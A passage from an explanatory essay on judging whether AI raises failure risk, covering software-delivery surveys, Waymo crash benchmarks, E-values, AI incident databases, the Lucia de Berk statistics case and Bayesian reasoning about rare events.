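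The 2025 result has no such translation. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that this time the team measured effects in standard deviations. The result shows that heavy AI users reported more instability than otherwise similar people, but not how many more deployments failed.

The same people reported both their AI use and their failures, at a single point in time. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. DORA itself cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, though the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. Teams may also turn to AI because they are already in trouble.

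Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes passing through weak controls. This can explain a higher deployment failure rate only if the extra volume also overloads tests or reviewers.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts temporary instability after adoption. Its figures for a rise in the change failure rate, from 5% to 6%, are assumptions in a sample cost calculator rather than findings (InfoQ, 2026).

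Vendors give much larger numbers. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in data on 22,000 developers. Cortex, which also sells software for managing engineering teams, has put the rise at 23.5%. This tenfold difference suggests that the figure depends heavily on which customers a vendor counts and what it calls an incident. Faros also found that pull requests had grown by 51%, so relative to the amount of code, incidents rose to roughly 2.3 times their old level, not 3.4 times.

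Before attributing either figure to AI, a reader would want to know whether the same companies supplied the data throughout and kept the same definition of an incident. The most important question is what happened at similar companies that used AI less. Without that comparison, job cuts or a new incident-logging system could explain some or all of the rise.

None of the controlled comparisons above counts outages. They give good evidence that coding tools can make code more complex, and mixed evidence on whether AI-written changes are reverted more often. The claim that AI-assisted work causes more outages is supported only by studies with weaker designs.

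### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a more direct comparison because their mileage is reliably recorded. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

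| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Even three crashes can support a strong conclusion when 58 were expected. The estimate has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), summarizing earlier work, gives an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, less than a thirtieth of the distance Waymo has now driven.

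#### Which human drivers?

Waymo has driven so many miles that chance is a minor worry, and the argument is about the human benchmark. Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, whereas Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal government. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, which some critics might consider generous, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

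Location matters more. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its San Francisco cars show a 90% reduction against the San Francisco benchmark, but would show 66% against the Phoenix one. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive within each city, but it cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

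The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it is the right one for asking how Waymo differs from the traffic already on the road. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional in a new car needs a different benchmark, which insurance claims partly provide. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. Waymo says no public data would allow a similar comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types.

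A benchmark can nearly double or halve depending on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. An average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to use the second figure. Using the first would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous by comparison.

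Comparing types of crash provides a further check. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. We would expect a smaller reduction in rear-end crashes if human drivers often hit the Waymo from behind, since the car can do less to avoid being hit that way. These rates don't account for Waymo trips that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all, so they don't measure the total effect on crashes.

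#### The first few crashes

Comparisons based on few miles were much less certain. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers working for Uber, who had 15.5 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 14.1, based on 14 crashes in about a million miles. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 8 to 24, so there was too little data to tell whether Waymo was better or worse than the human drivers.

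Cruise, then a rival company, had 27 crashes in 461,000 miles of its driverless pilot. Its rate of 58.6 per million miles (interval about 39 to 85) was nearly four times the Uber rate. But the study also included human ride-hailing rates of 36.2 and 50.5 from Cruise's own reports, and Cruise's driverless rate was only about 1.2 times the higher of these. Sources that record minor bumps more thoroughly will give higher rates, so people who agree on Cruise's crash count could still defend very different conclusions about Cruise, depending on which human rate they use.

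Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025, had driven even fewer miles. Tesla told investors on 23 July that the cars had driven more than 7,000 miles, and it reported three crashes for that month to federal regulators. Dividing the crashes by the miles gives about 430 crashes per million miles, with an interval from about 90 to 1,250. The low end of that range is above all three human rates for San Francisco.

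The division is not sound, however, because the mileage figure omits the last week of the month and "more than 7,000" sets no upper limit. If the true distance was 20,000 miles, the interval would start at about 31 per million, which is below two of the human rates. The crash reports also include minor contact that a human driver might never report, and each car had a Tesla employee aboard to intervene. The three crashes were a poor basis for estimating how many times more dangerous Tesla's cars were, though they were a good reason to ask the company for its exact mileage.

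### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Outside a randomised experiment, someone can always suggest a confounder that the analyst didn't measure. The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, measures how strong that confounder would have to be to explain away the observed association.

Suppose some systems are fragile and nobody has recorded which. Let a be how many times more common fragile systems are among AI-assisted changes than among others, and b how many times more likely a change to a fragile system is to fail. If AI has no effect, the largest risk ratio that this confounder can create is

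ab / (a + b − 1)

Now suppose that both associations are equally strong, so that a and b both equal E. To produce an observed ratio RR, we need E² / (2E − 1) = RR, which gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2, E is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To fully explain this ratio, fragile systems would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among AI-assisted changes and make failure at least 3.4 times as likely. One association can be weaker if the other is stronger. If fragile systems were ten times as common among AI-assisted changes, they would need to make failure only 2.25 times as likely. For ratios below 1, we use the reciprocal, so 0.5 also gives 3.4.

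| Comparison | Ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts of AI-generated C++ at Google | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Reverts of Devin's changes | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| Build failures of AI-generated C++ at Google | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Reverts of Codex's changes | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| Waymo crashes with any reported injury | 0.18 | 10.7 |
| Invented firm's outages per month | 8 | 15.5 |

Ordinary differences in the work could explain the Devin result. If people were twice as likely to give Devin a risky kind of task, and such tasks were twice as likely to end in a revert, the ratio would be 1.33 with no difference in skill. Explaining Waymo's record the same way would require a factor that, even after the adjustment for location, differs about elevenfold between Waymo's driving and human driving and also changes the risk of an injury crash about elevenfold.

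The invented firm has the highest E-value in the table, though its evidence is among the weakest, because the E-value is calculated from the estimated ratio and doesn't account for chance. To allow for chance, we apply the formula to the end of the 95% interval closer to 1. For Waymo's injury crashes, this still gives an E-value of about 9. The firm's interval, 0.8 to 390, includes 1, so its E-value is 1 by definition. This means no confounder is needed to explain the result.

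The E-value also doesn't cover errors in the data. The rise in incidents per pull request among Faros's customers has an E-value of about 6.3, but the customers could have produced the rise just by starting to log minor glitches as incidents.

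## What incident databases can and cannot show

Comparing failures with and without AI requires records of both, but most public claims about AI incidents rely on two collections that cover only failures involving AI. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had numbered its incidents up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which held about 19,660 entries in December 2026. These include hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

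### How a failure becomes an entry

The AIID depends on people sending in articles. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions, mostly by passing on news stories they happened to read. Editors then decide whether a story describes a specific event, whether the event caused or nearly caused real harm, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations without deciding whether they are true.

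The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models decide whether each AI-related group describes an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model writes the entry from three of the articles. The system collects articles for four days, and a later story about the same event is likely to become a separate entry.

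Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. The reporting probability is the chance of passing all six. If each filter lets through half of what reaches it, 1 incident in 64 becomes an entry. If each lets through 60%, about 1 in 21 does, so entries would roughly triple even if AI were no more common or dangerous.

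Incident databases readily record a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in English, but seldom a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Company outages often go unrecorded because companies don't disclose them. Amazon said no customers had inquired about its December 2025 outage, which might never have reached either database if employees had not spoken to a newspaper.

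The number of entries also depends on how hard the editors look. The AI Incident Database (2026) gained 109 entries from February to April, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 more from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backward through the local press. Others describe events from years earlier, such as the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in 2023. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

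It is also unclear what one entry represents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for their study of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, by contrast, 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries about chatbots in general. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A faulty agent that takes down 1,000 companies could therefore count as one incident or 1,000.

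### From allegation to settled fact

The OECD monitor's entry on Amazon's March 2026 outages, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, presents the cause as settled. According to the entry, the outages happened "due to code changes assisted by generative AI tools" that Amazon had not reviewed properly. It omits Amazon's own explanation, user error.

The OECD's entry on the December 2025 outage, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, mentions user error but adds that the tool's actions "were central to the events". It describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the employees said that engineers had let Kiro make them. It also counts at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, without mentioning that Amazon denied the second.

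A language model writes each summary when the entry first appears, using at most a few days of coverage, so the summary may never reflect a later denial or investigation. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it does not verify the information. But someone who downloads and tallies the entries will count both entries as cases in which AI caused an outage.

The AIID's human editors are more careful, and many of their titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly", but a count of the entries also drops these qualifiers. A list of unverified allegations cannot guarantee a hard lower bound on the true harm, though Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harm as one.

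Press coverage can quickly give more authority to a claim drawn from an incident database. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 AIID blog post that called fraud using deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people, "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

### A test against mandatory records

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where researchers can check a news-based database. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report how many miles their cars drive and must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of the AIID's 75 self-driving incidents, which run from July 2014 to February 2025, with California's counts from January 2019 onward. (They give the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74.) The AIID had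 between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

The two series had a correlation of 0.123. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for, here 1.5%. Because news can lag behind events, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant and corresponds to only 4% of the variation.

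They then sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level of incidents and the recent trend. The AIID and California's records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Two unrelated series that used each phase as often as these did would agree in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

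(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

This result makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never applied to California, so the phases could not match. In the other 39 months, they matched about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth by chance (a kappa of about 0.15). That is still poor, and a database with no entries in more than half the months is of little use for tracking monthly risk.

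Abraham and colleagues also ran PELT, the changepoint method, on both series.

| | Breaks found |
|---|---|
| AIID | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| California | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Two of the AIID's three breaks match California's exactly, but this could be a coincidence. Every date in the table falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month as a possible break. That leaves 14 possible dates, and breaks placed at random among them would produce at least two matches about 27% of the time.

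Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage records to calculate incidents per million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, with a p-value of 0.274. If the true rate had been constant, a slope at least that far from zero would have appeared 27% of the time. They suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that, but they do not establish that the cars became safer per mile. Because the incidents came from news reports, even a clear fall could have reflected journalists losing interest.

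The AIID and California's records cover slightly different events. The AIID includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while California's records include collisions too minor for the news. This difference explains some of the mismatch, but anyone using the AIID to judge the risk in one place would face the same difficulty.

### Could experts read the database better?

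Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot determine the phase of risk from the AIID alone, but that a panel of experts could. To illustrate this, they read the self-driving reports themselves, leaving out Tesla, and picked three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a June 2022 incident that marked the arrival of its rival Cruise, and the October 2023 incident that led Cruise to withdraw. An informed reader can learn from such reports, but not from a monthly count, that a company has entered or left the market.

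This is a weak test because no panel met, and the people who chose the turning points had California's records and already knew what had happened. The nearest breaks in California's collision counts came six months before the June 2022 incident and two months before the October 2023 one.

A more serious problem is that Abraham and colleagues assume companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect miles driven. Anyone who suspects a deployment has raised risk needs to test that assumption. They acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A fairer trial would hide the mandatory records from a panel, ask it to name the phases, and compare its answers with those of experts who had not seen the database either.

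### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question instead of a database. The question has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable risk event, and a timeframe. Their main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it.

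The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods, preferably by direct measurement, otherwise from a combination of partial sources, and failing that from expert judgement. If expert estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst bases the classification on the trends in harm and exposure.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
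|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing two periods can show whether incidents became more frequent even when most go unreported. If only 1% of incidents become public in both years, each count will be far too low, but the ratio between them will still be right. The method fails when the reporting probability changes between the periods, as it may well do when AI is in the news.

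Mengesha and colleagues classified the self-harm example as "mitigating" because the estimated share of conversations that went wrong fell while exposure grew. To estimate exposure, they took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied that rate to all US chatbot users, a group they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's own tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

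The incident databases contribute only a lower bound, which is far too low to affect the result, so the estimated improvement per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT and at the same time. If ChatGPT had two thirds of the use in 2025 and the others had not improved at all, the share of conversations that went wrong would have fallen only to about 42%, rather than 33%, and total harm would have doubled instead of rising by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues warn that "mitigating" can describe a large and growing amount of harm.

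They abstained from classifying cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not report their attempts and no one knows how many there are. The invented firm should probably abstain too. Its per-change rate ratio of 2.7 and its tripled output would count as "escalating", but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.26 to 130, a factor of 500.

### Usage and incidents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to find a single rate for the most advanced AI models, similar to road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages the growth in AIID entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. Its usage index averages the growth in users, messages, text processed and business spending.

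From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold, or roughly 100% a year, while the usage index grew 19-fold, or roughly 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by about 80%. It also fell in 44 of the 45 recalculations that left out one or two of the data series.

Leaving out some series does not correct a bias that most of them share. If the chance of an incident being recorded had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the true number of incidents per use would not have fallen at all. A drop like this is possible because journalists may stop writing about failures that have become routine, and volunteer editors cannot increase their work 19-fold. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AIID has grown enough to outweigh the effect of greater public attention to AI.

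Trout and colleagues list several other weaknesses in their study. It has only three yearly data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The company figures include misuse that was prevented, and they rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse. Most of the usage measures concern consumers, although the study is mainly about business agents. Trout and colleagues conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents, and draw no firmer conclusion about the level of risk or the severity of losses.

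The size of the fall in incidents relative to AI use depends heavily on which measures are compared. Entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) fell by 91% relative to business spending on AI models over the two years, but most of the incidents involve consumers, so the two series describe different activities. The only comparison within a single company is for OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%.

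The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, a still weaker denominator. That share would fall if newspapers published more about AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

### Selection by suspect

Even a complete list of AI incidents could not show that AI raises risk, because it would leave out every failure that happened without AI. The invented firm's outage in month 7 would not appear in an AI incident database, since the firm had no agents then. All four later outages could appear if agents had some part in them. The database would then show a rise from zero to four, even if the firm had had ten outages in the year before it deployed agents.

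Adding the missing failures afterwards may not solve the problem if the people compiling the list already have a suspect. The clearest precedent is the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse. As *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) recounts, she was convicted of four murders in 2003 and, after an appeal, of seven in 2004. A court acquitted her at a retrial in 2010.

*Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the figures that the court's statistical expert used. In those figures, an "incident" was a death or resuscitation that seemed suspicious.

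| | Children's hospital | Second hospital, ward 41 | Second hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The expert, psychologist Henk Elffers, calculated for each of three wards the chance that an innocent nurse would be present at so many incidents. He multiplied the results and told the court that the chance was 1 in 342 million. Multiplying them was a mistake, because the product shrinks with every ward a nurse works on. A nurse with an ordinary result of 50% on each of 20 wards would get a figure of about 1 in a million.

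Pooling the three wards avoids the multiplication and gives about 1 in 3.8 million. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) gives 1 in 1,000 using Fisher's method, the standard way to combine such results. That appears to be an error, since the method needs only the product and the number of results, and with these figures it gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

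The assumption that all nurses are equally likely to encounter an incident made a much larger difference. Some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, and some work more nights or weekends. When Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong allowed the rate to vary between nurses, the chance rose to 1 in 49. Their model favours de Berk, because it assumes a two-thirds chance that, of any two nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate. They also included her own shifts when estimating the average rate. Using only the shifts she did not work would give about 1 in 640, still more than 500,000 times the chance the court heard.

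All these calculations take the counts as given, but the counts were the weakest part of the case. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied on the memories of witnesses who knew she was the suspect. Several medical experts classed events as suspicious explicitly because she had been there. One incident was no longer counted after it turned out to have happened during her holiday. The ward at the children's hospital had also had even more incidents two years earlier, under a different name, although Elffers had assumed they were unusually common that year.

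A few missing incidents can change the result. On the children's ward alone, the chance of all eight incidents falling in de Berk's shifts was 1 in 9 million. If investigators had overlooked four incidents in the 887 shifts she did not work, the corrected figure would be 1 in 30,000, and if they had overlooked eight, it would be 1 in 1,900.

The invented firm's evidence is even more fragile. If its staff had forgotten one severe outage from the year before it deployed the agents, the chance of at least four outages falling in the last six months would rise from 4.5% to 10%, and with two forgotten outages it would be 17%. Staff might well forget them, because no one was looking for a pattern at the time.

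Managers who suspect agents of causing outages may also classify new outages differently when an agent was involved. Suppose agents make half of a firm's changes and are as risky as its engineers. If managers classify 60% of the outages involving agents as severe but only 30% of the others, agents will appear to cause twice as many severe outages. To avoid this, the firm can have someone classify the outages without knowing whether an agent was involved, and apply the same definition of "severe" to the old records.

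## Updating a probability on a few rare events

A firm with complete and fairly classified records still has to decide how strongly to believe that its agents raised the risk. The exact test's 4.5% is not the probability that the invented firm's agents made no difference. To calculate that probability, we also need a prior, which is the probability before seeing the outages.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

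Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose we know that the firm's base rate is one severe outage a year, and we compare two hypotheses: the rate stayed the same when the agents arrived, or it tripled. Over six months we would expect 0.5 outages at the old rate and 1.5 at the tripled rate. The Poisson formula gives a 0.16% chance of exactly four outages at the old rate and a 4.7% chance at the tripled rate. The likelihood ratio is

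(1.5⁴ × e^(−1.5)) / (0.5⁴ × e^(−0.5)) = 3⁴ / e = 81/e ≈ 30

A manager who gave tripling a 10% chance beforehand starts with odds of 1/9. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of about 3.3, or a probability of 77%.

The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative we compare with an unchanged rate. It is about 10 for a doubled rate and peaks at 124 for an eightfold rise, which is the rise the firm observed. For a rate 20 times as high it falls to 12, because four outages would then be surprisingly few. An analyst who chooses the eightfold alternative after seeing the outages will therefore overstate the evidence.

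Now suppose we want to know whether each change has become riskier. The firm ships three times as many changes, so we would expect 1.5 outages even if the risk per change stayed the same, and 4.5 if it tripled. The likelihood ratio falls to 81/e³, or about 4, and a 10% prior rises only to 31%.

### Estimating the rate itself

The true rate need not be exactly the same as before or exactly three times as high. The *gamma-Poisson model* gives a probability to every possible rate. Its prior is a gamma distribution, whose density at a rate λ is proportional to

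λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

This prior has mean a/b, and we can think of the prior as what we would know after seeing a outages in b years. If k outages then happen in T years, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b, so its mean is (a + k)/(b + T).

The table shows what four outages in half a year do to two priors that both expect one outage a year.

| | Vague prior: gamma(2, 2 years) | Firm prior: gamma(20, 20 years) |
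|---|---|---|
| Mean rate before | 1 a year | 1 a year |
| Mean rate after | 6/2.5 = 2.4 a year | 24/20.5 = 1.17 a year |
| 95% range after | 0.9 to 4.7 | 0.75 to 1.7 |
| Chance that the rate exceeds two a year | 62% | under 1% |

The new mean is also a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate of eight a year. The weight on the observed rate is T/(T + b), which is 20% with the vague prior and 2.4% with the firm one. Insurers use the same kind of formula to set premiums, combining a customer's claims with the average for similar customers. They call the weight on the customer's own record its *credibility*.

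### Where a prior comes from

A firm's own history is the obvious source for a prior. Twenty outages in 20 years would be strong evidence about the rate *without* agents, but using them as a gamma(20, 20 years) prior for the rate *with* agents assumes that agents make little difference, which is the point in dispute.

The invented firm, by contrast, has only one year of history, so even its base rate is uncertain. If we give the base rate the vague prior and update on all 18 months, the likelihood ratio for a tripling falls from 30 to 14, and the posterior probability falls from 77% to 61%.

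Data from other firms can help set the width of the prior. Suppose 50 similar firms that already use agents average one severe outage a year. If they all had the same underlying rate, their yearly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, with a variance of about 1. If the variance is 1.5, the extra 0.5 reflects real differences between firms, and the gamma prior with mean 1 and variance 0.5 is gamma(2, 2 years). A variance of 1.05 would give gamma(20, 20 years). Fifty firms would barely be enough to distinguish these two cases.

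Statisticians call this approach *partial pooling*. The invented firm's own record alone would give an estimate of eight outages a year, and the other firms' records alone would give an estimate of one a year. Partial pooling gives 2.4 a year if firms differ a lot and 1.17 if they are nearly alike.

Engineering analysis can also supply a prior. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) combined experts' assessments of reactor safety with the historical record. The experts expected one core melt per 15,000 years of reactor operation, but there had been 11 in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. Lévêque treated the experts' view as equivalent to 25,000 reactor-years of experience, which gave a combined estimate of one per 3,100. The paper gives no source for the 25,000. Using 2,500 instead would have given one per 1,500, and using 250,000 would have given one per 9,700.

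### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The *rule of three* therefore uses 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that has not happened in n trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report no complications in a sample of more than 30 patients.

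If one in 2,000 of a firm's changes normally causes an outage, an agent would need to make 6,000 changes without an outage before the upper bound fell to that rate. The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed and recorded. *Missing data as data* points out that a lack of reported burglaries means much more if 99% of the population responded than if 10% did. If only one outage in ten is reported, the bound after n changes is 30/n.

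An upper bound on a risk can be far higher than the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye for medical scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, or 12 times the old risk, but this doesn't mean the new dye is probably worse. The result is also little evidence that it is better, because the old dye would cause no reactions in 78% of groups of 167 patients.

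The 95% bound varies even among priors designed to express ignorance. The two most common priors of this kind give 1.8% and 1.1%, and others can give a bound as close to zero as the analyst likes. Winkler and colleagues add that these priors usually give a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react, which no doctor would believe.

One of these priors leads to Laplace's *rule of succession*. After k events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is

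(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. After 5,000 years of daily sunrises, the rule gives a 1 in 1.8 million chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Lévêque objects that Laplace, a gifted astronomer, chose a prior as if he knew nothing about the movement of the sun. Applied to software, the rule similarly ignores the ordinary outage rate of 1 in 2,000 changes. After 1,000 changes without an outage, it gives a risk of 1 in 1,002 for the next change, about twice the ordinary rate.

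Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what is known. Their prior for the new dye has the same average risk as the old one, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no reaction, the estimate falls to 0.022%. This sevenfold drop seems too large for such weak evidence. The estimate drops so far because the prior is equivalent to only 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, which puts most of its probability on risks very close to zero. With a prior that had the same mean but was equivalent to 1,000 patients, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.13%.

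The same number determines how much the first event changes the estimate. If the prior and earlier data are equivalent to a events, one more event multiplies the estimate by (a + 1)/a. A single reaction among the 167 patients would have made the estimate 25 times as high as with none. With a prior equivalent to 20 events, one more event raises the estimate by only 5%.

### When caution backfires

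Analysts often use a high estimate of a risk to be cautious, but this can make the conclusion less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a trial screening programme. About 13,000 babies had already correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 on the false-positive rate, which would give Casey less than a 2% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%, so the cautious false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely.

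A firm can make the same mistake by using a cautious upper bound as its base rate. If it had one outage in the year before it deployed the agents, the 95% upper bound on the old rate is 4.7 a year. At that rate, four or more outages in six months would happen 22% of the time, so the agents would look harmless even after four outages.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an analyst states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a driverless car has met a safety goal. To keep the conclusion cautious, the method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief is least favourable to the claim under test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to the claim that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The safety goal was a rate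 100 times lower.

If the car has had no fatalities, the least favourable prior gives a 90% chance that it only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than human drivers. After n miles, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(p − ε))

where p is the human fatality rate per mile and ε (epsilon) is the goal. A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19, which takes 69 million miles. The table compares this with a classical 95% bound and with a weaker prior. The last column applies the same methods to a car that has had one fatality.

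| Method | Miles needed with no fatalities | Miles needed with one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative, 90% confident beforehand | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative, 10% confident beforehand | 476 million | 2 billion |

One fatality has such a large effect because it changes the least favourable prior. Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that the car is almost perfect, with as little as one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles. After a fatality, the least favourable prior puts all the analyst's confidence in such a car, which would almost never kill anyone. If they assumed the car could be no safer than the goal, one fatality would raise the requirement only to about 500 million miles. Conservative inference needs fewer assumptions than a full prior, but its results can still depend heavily on one of them, in this case how safe the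 car could be.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that updates its car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the analyst is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the analyst is 99% confident, it needs 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The old version needed less because the analyst started out 90% confident that it met the safety goal, but has only indirect evidence about the new one. A firm that replaces the model behind its agents every few months should be similarly careful about relying on the agents' earlier record.

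In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied vague logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an analyst tries to use them conservatively.

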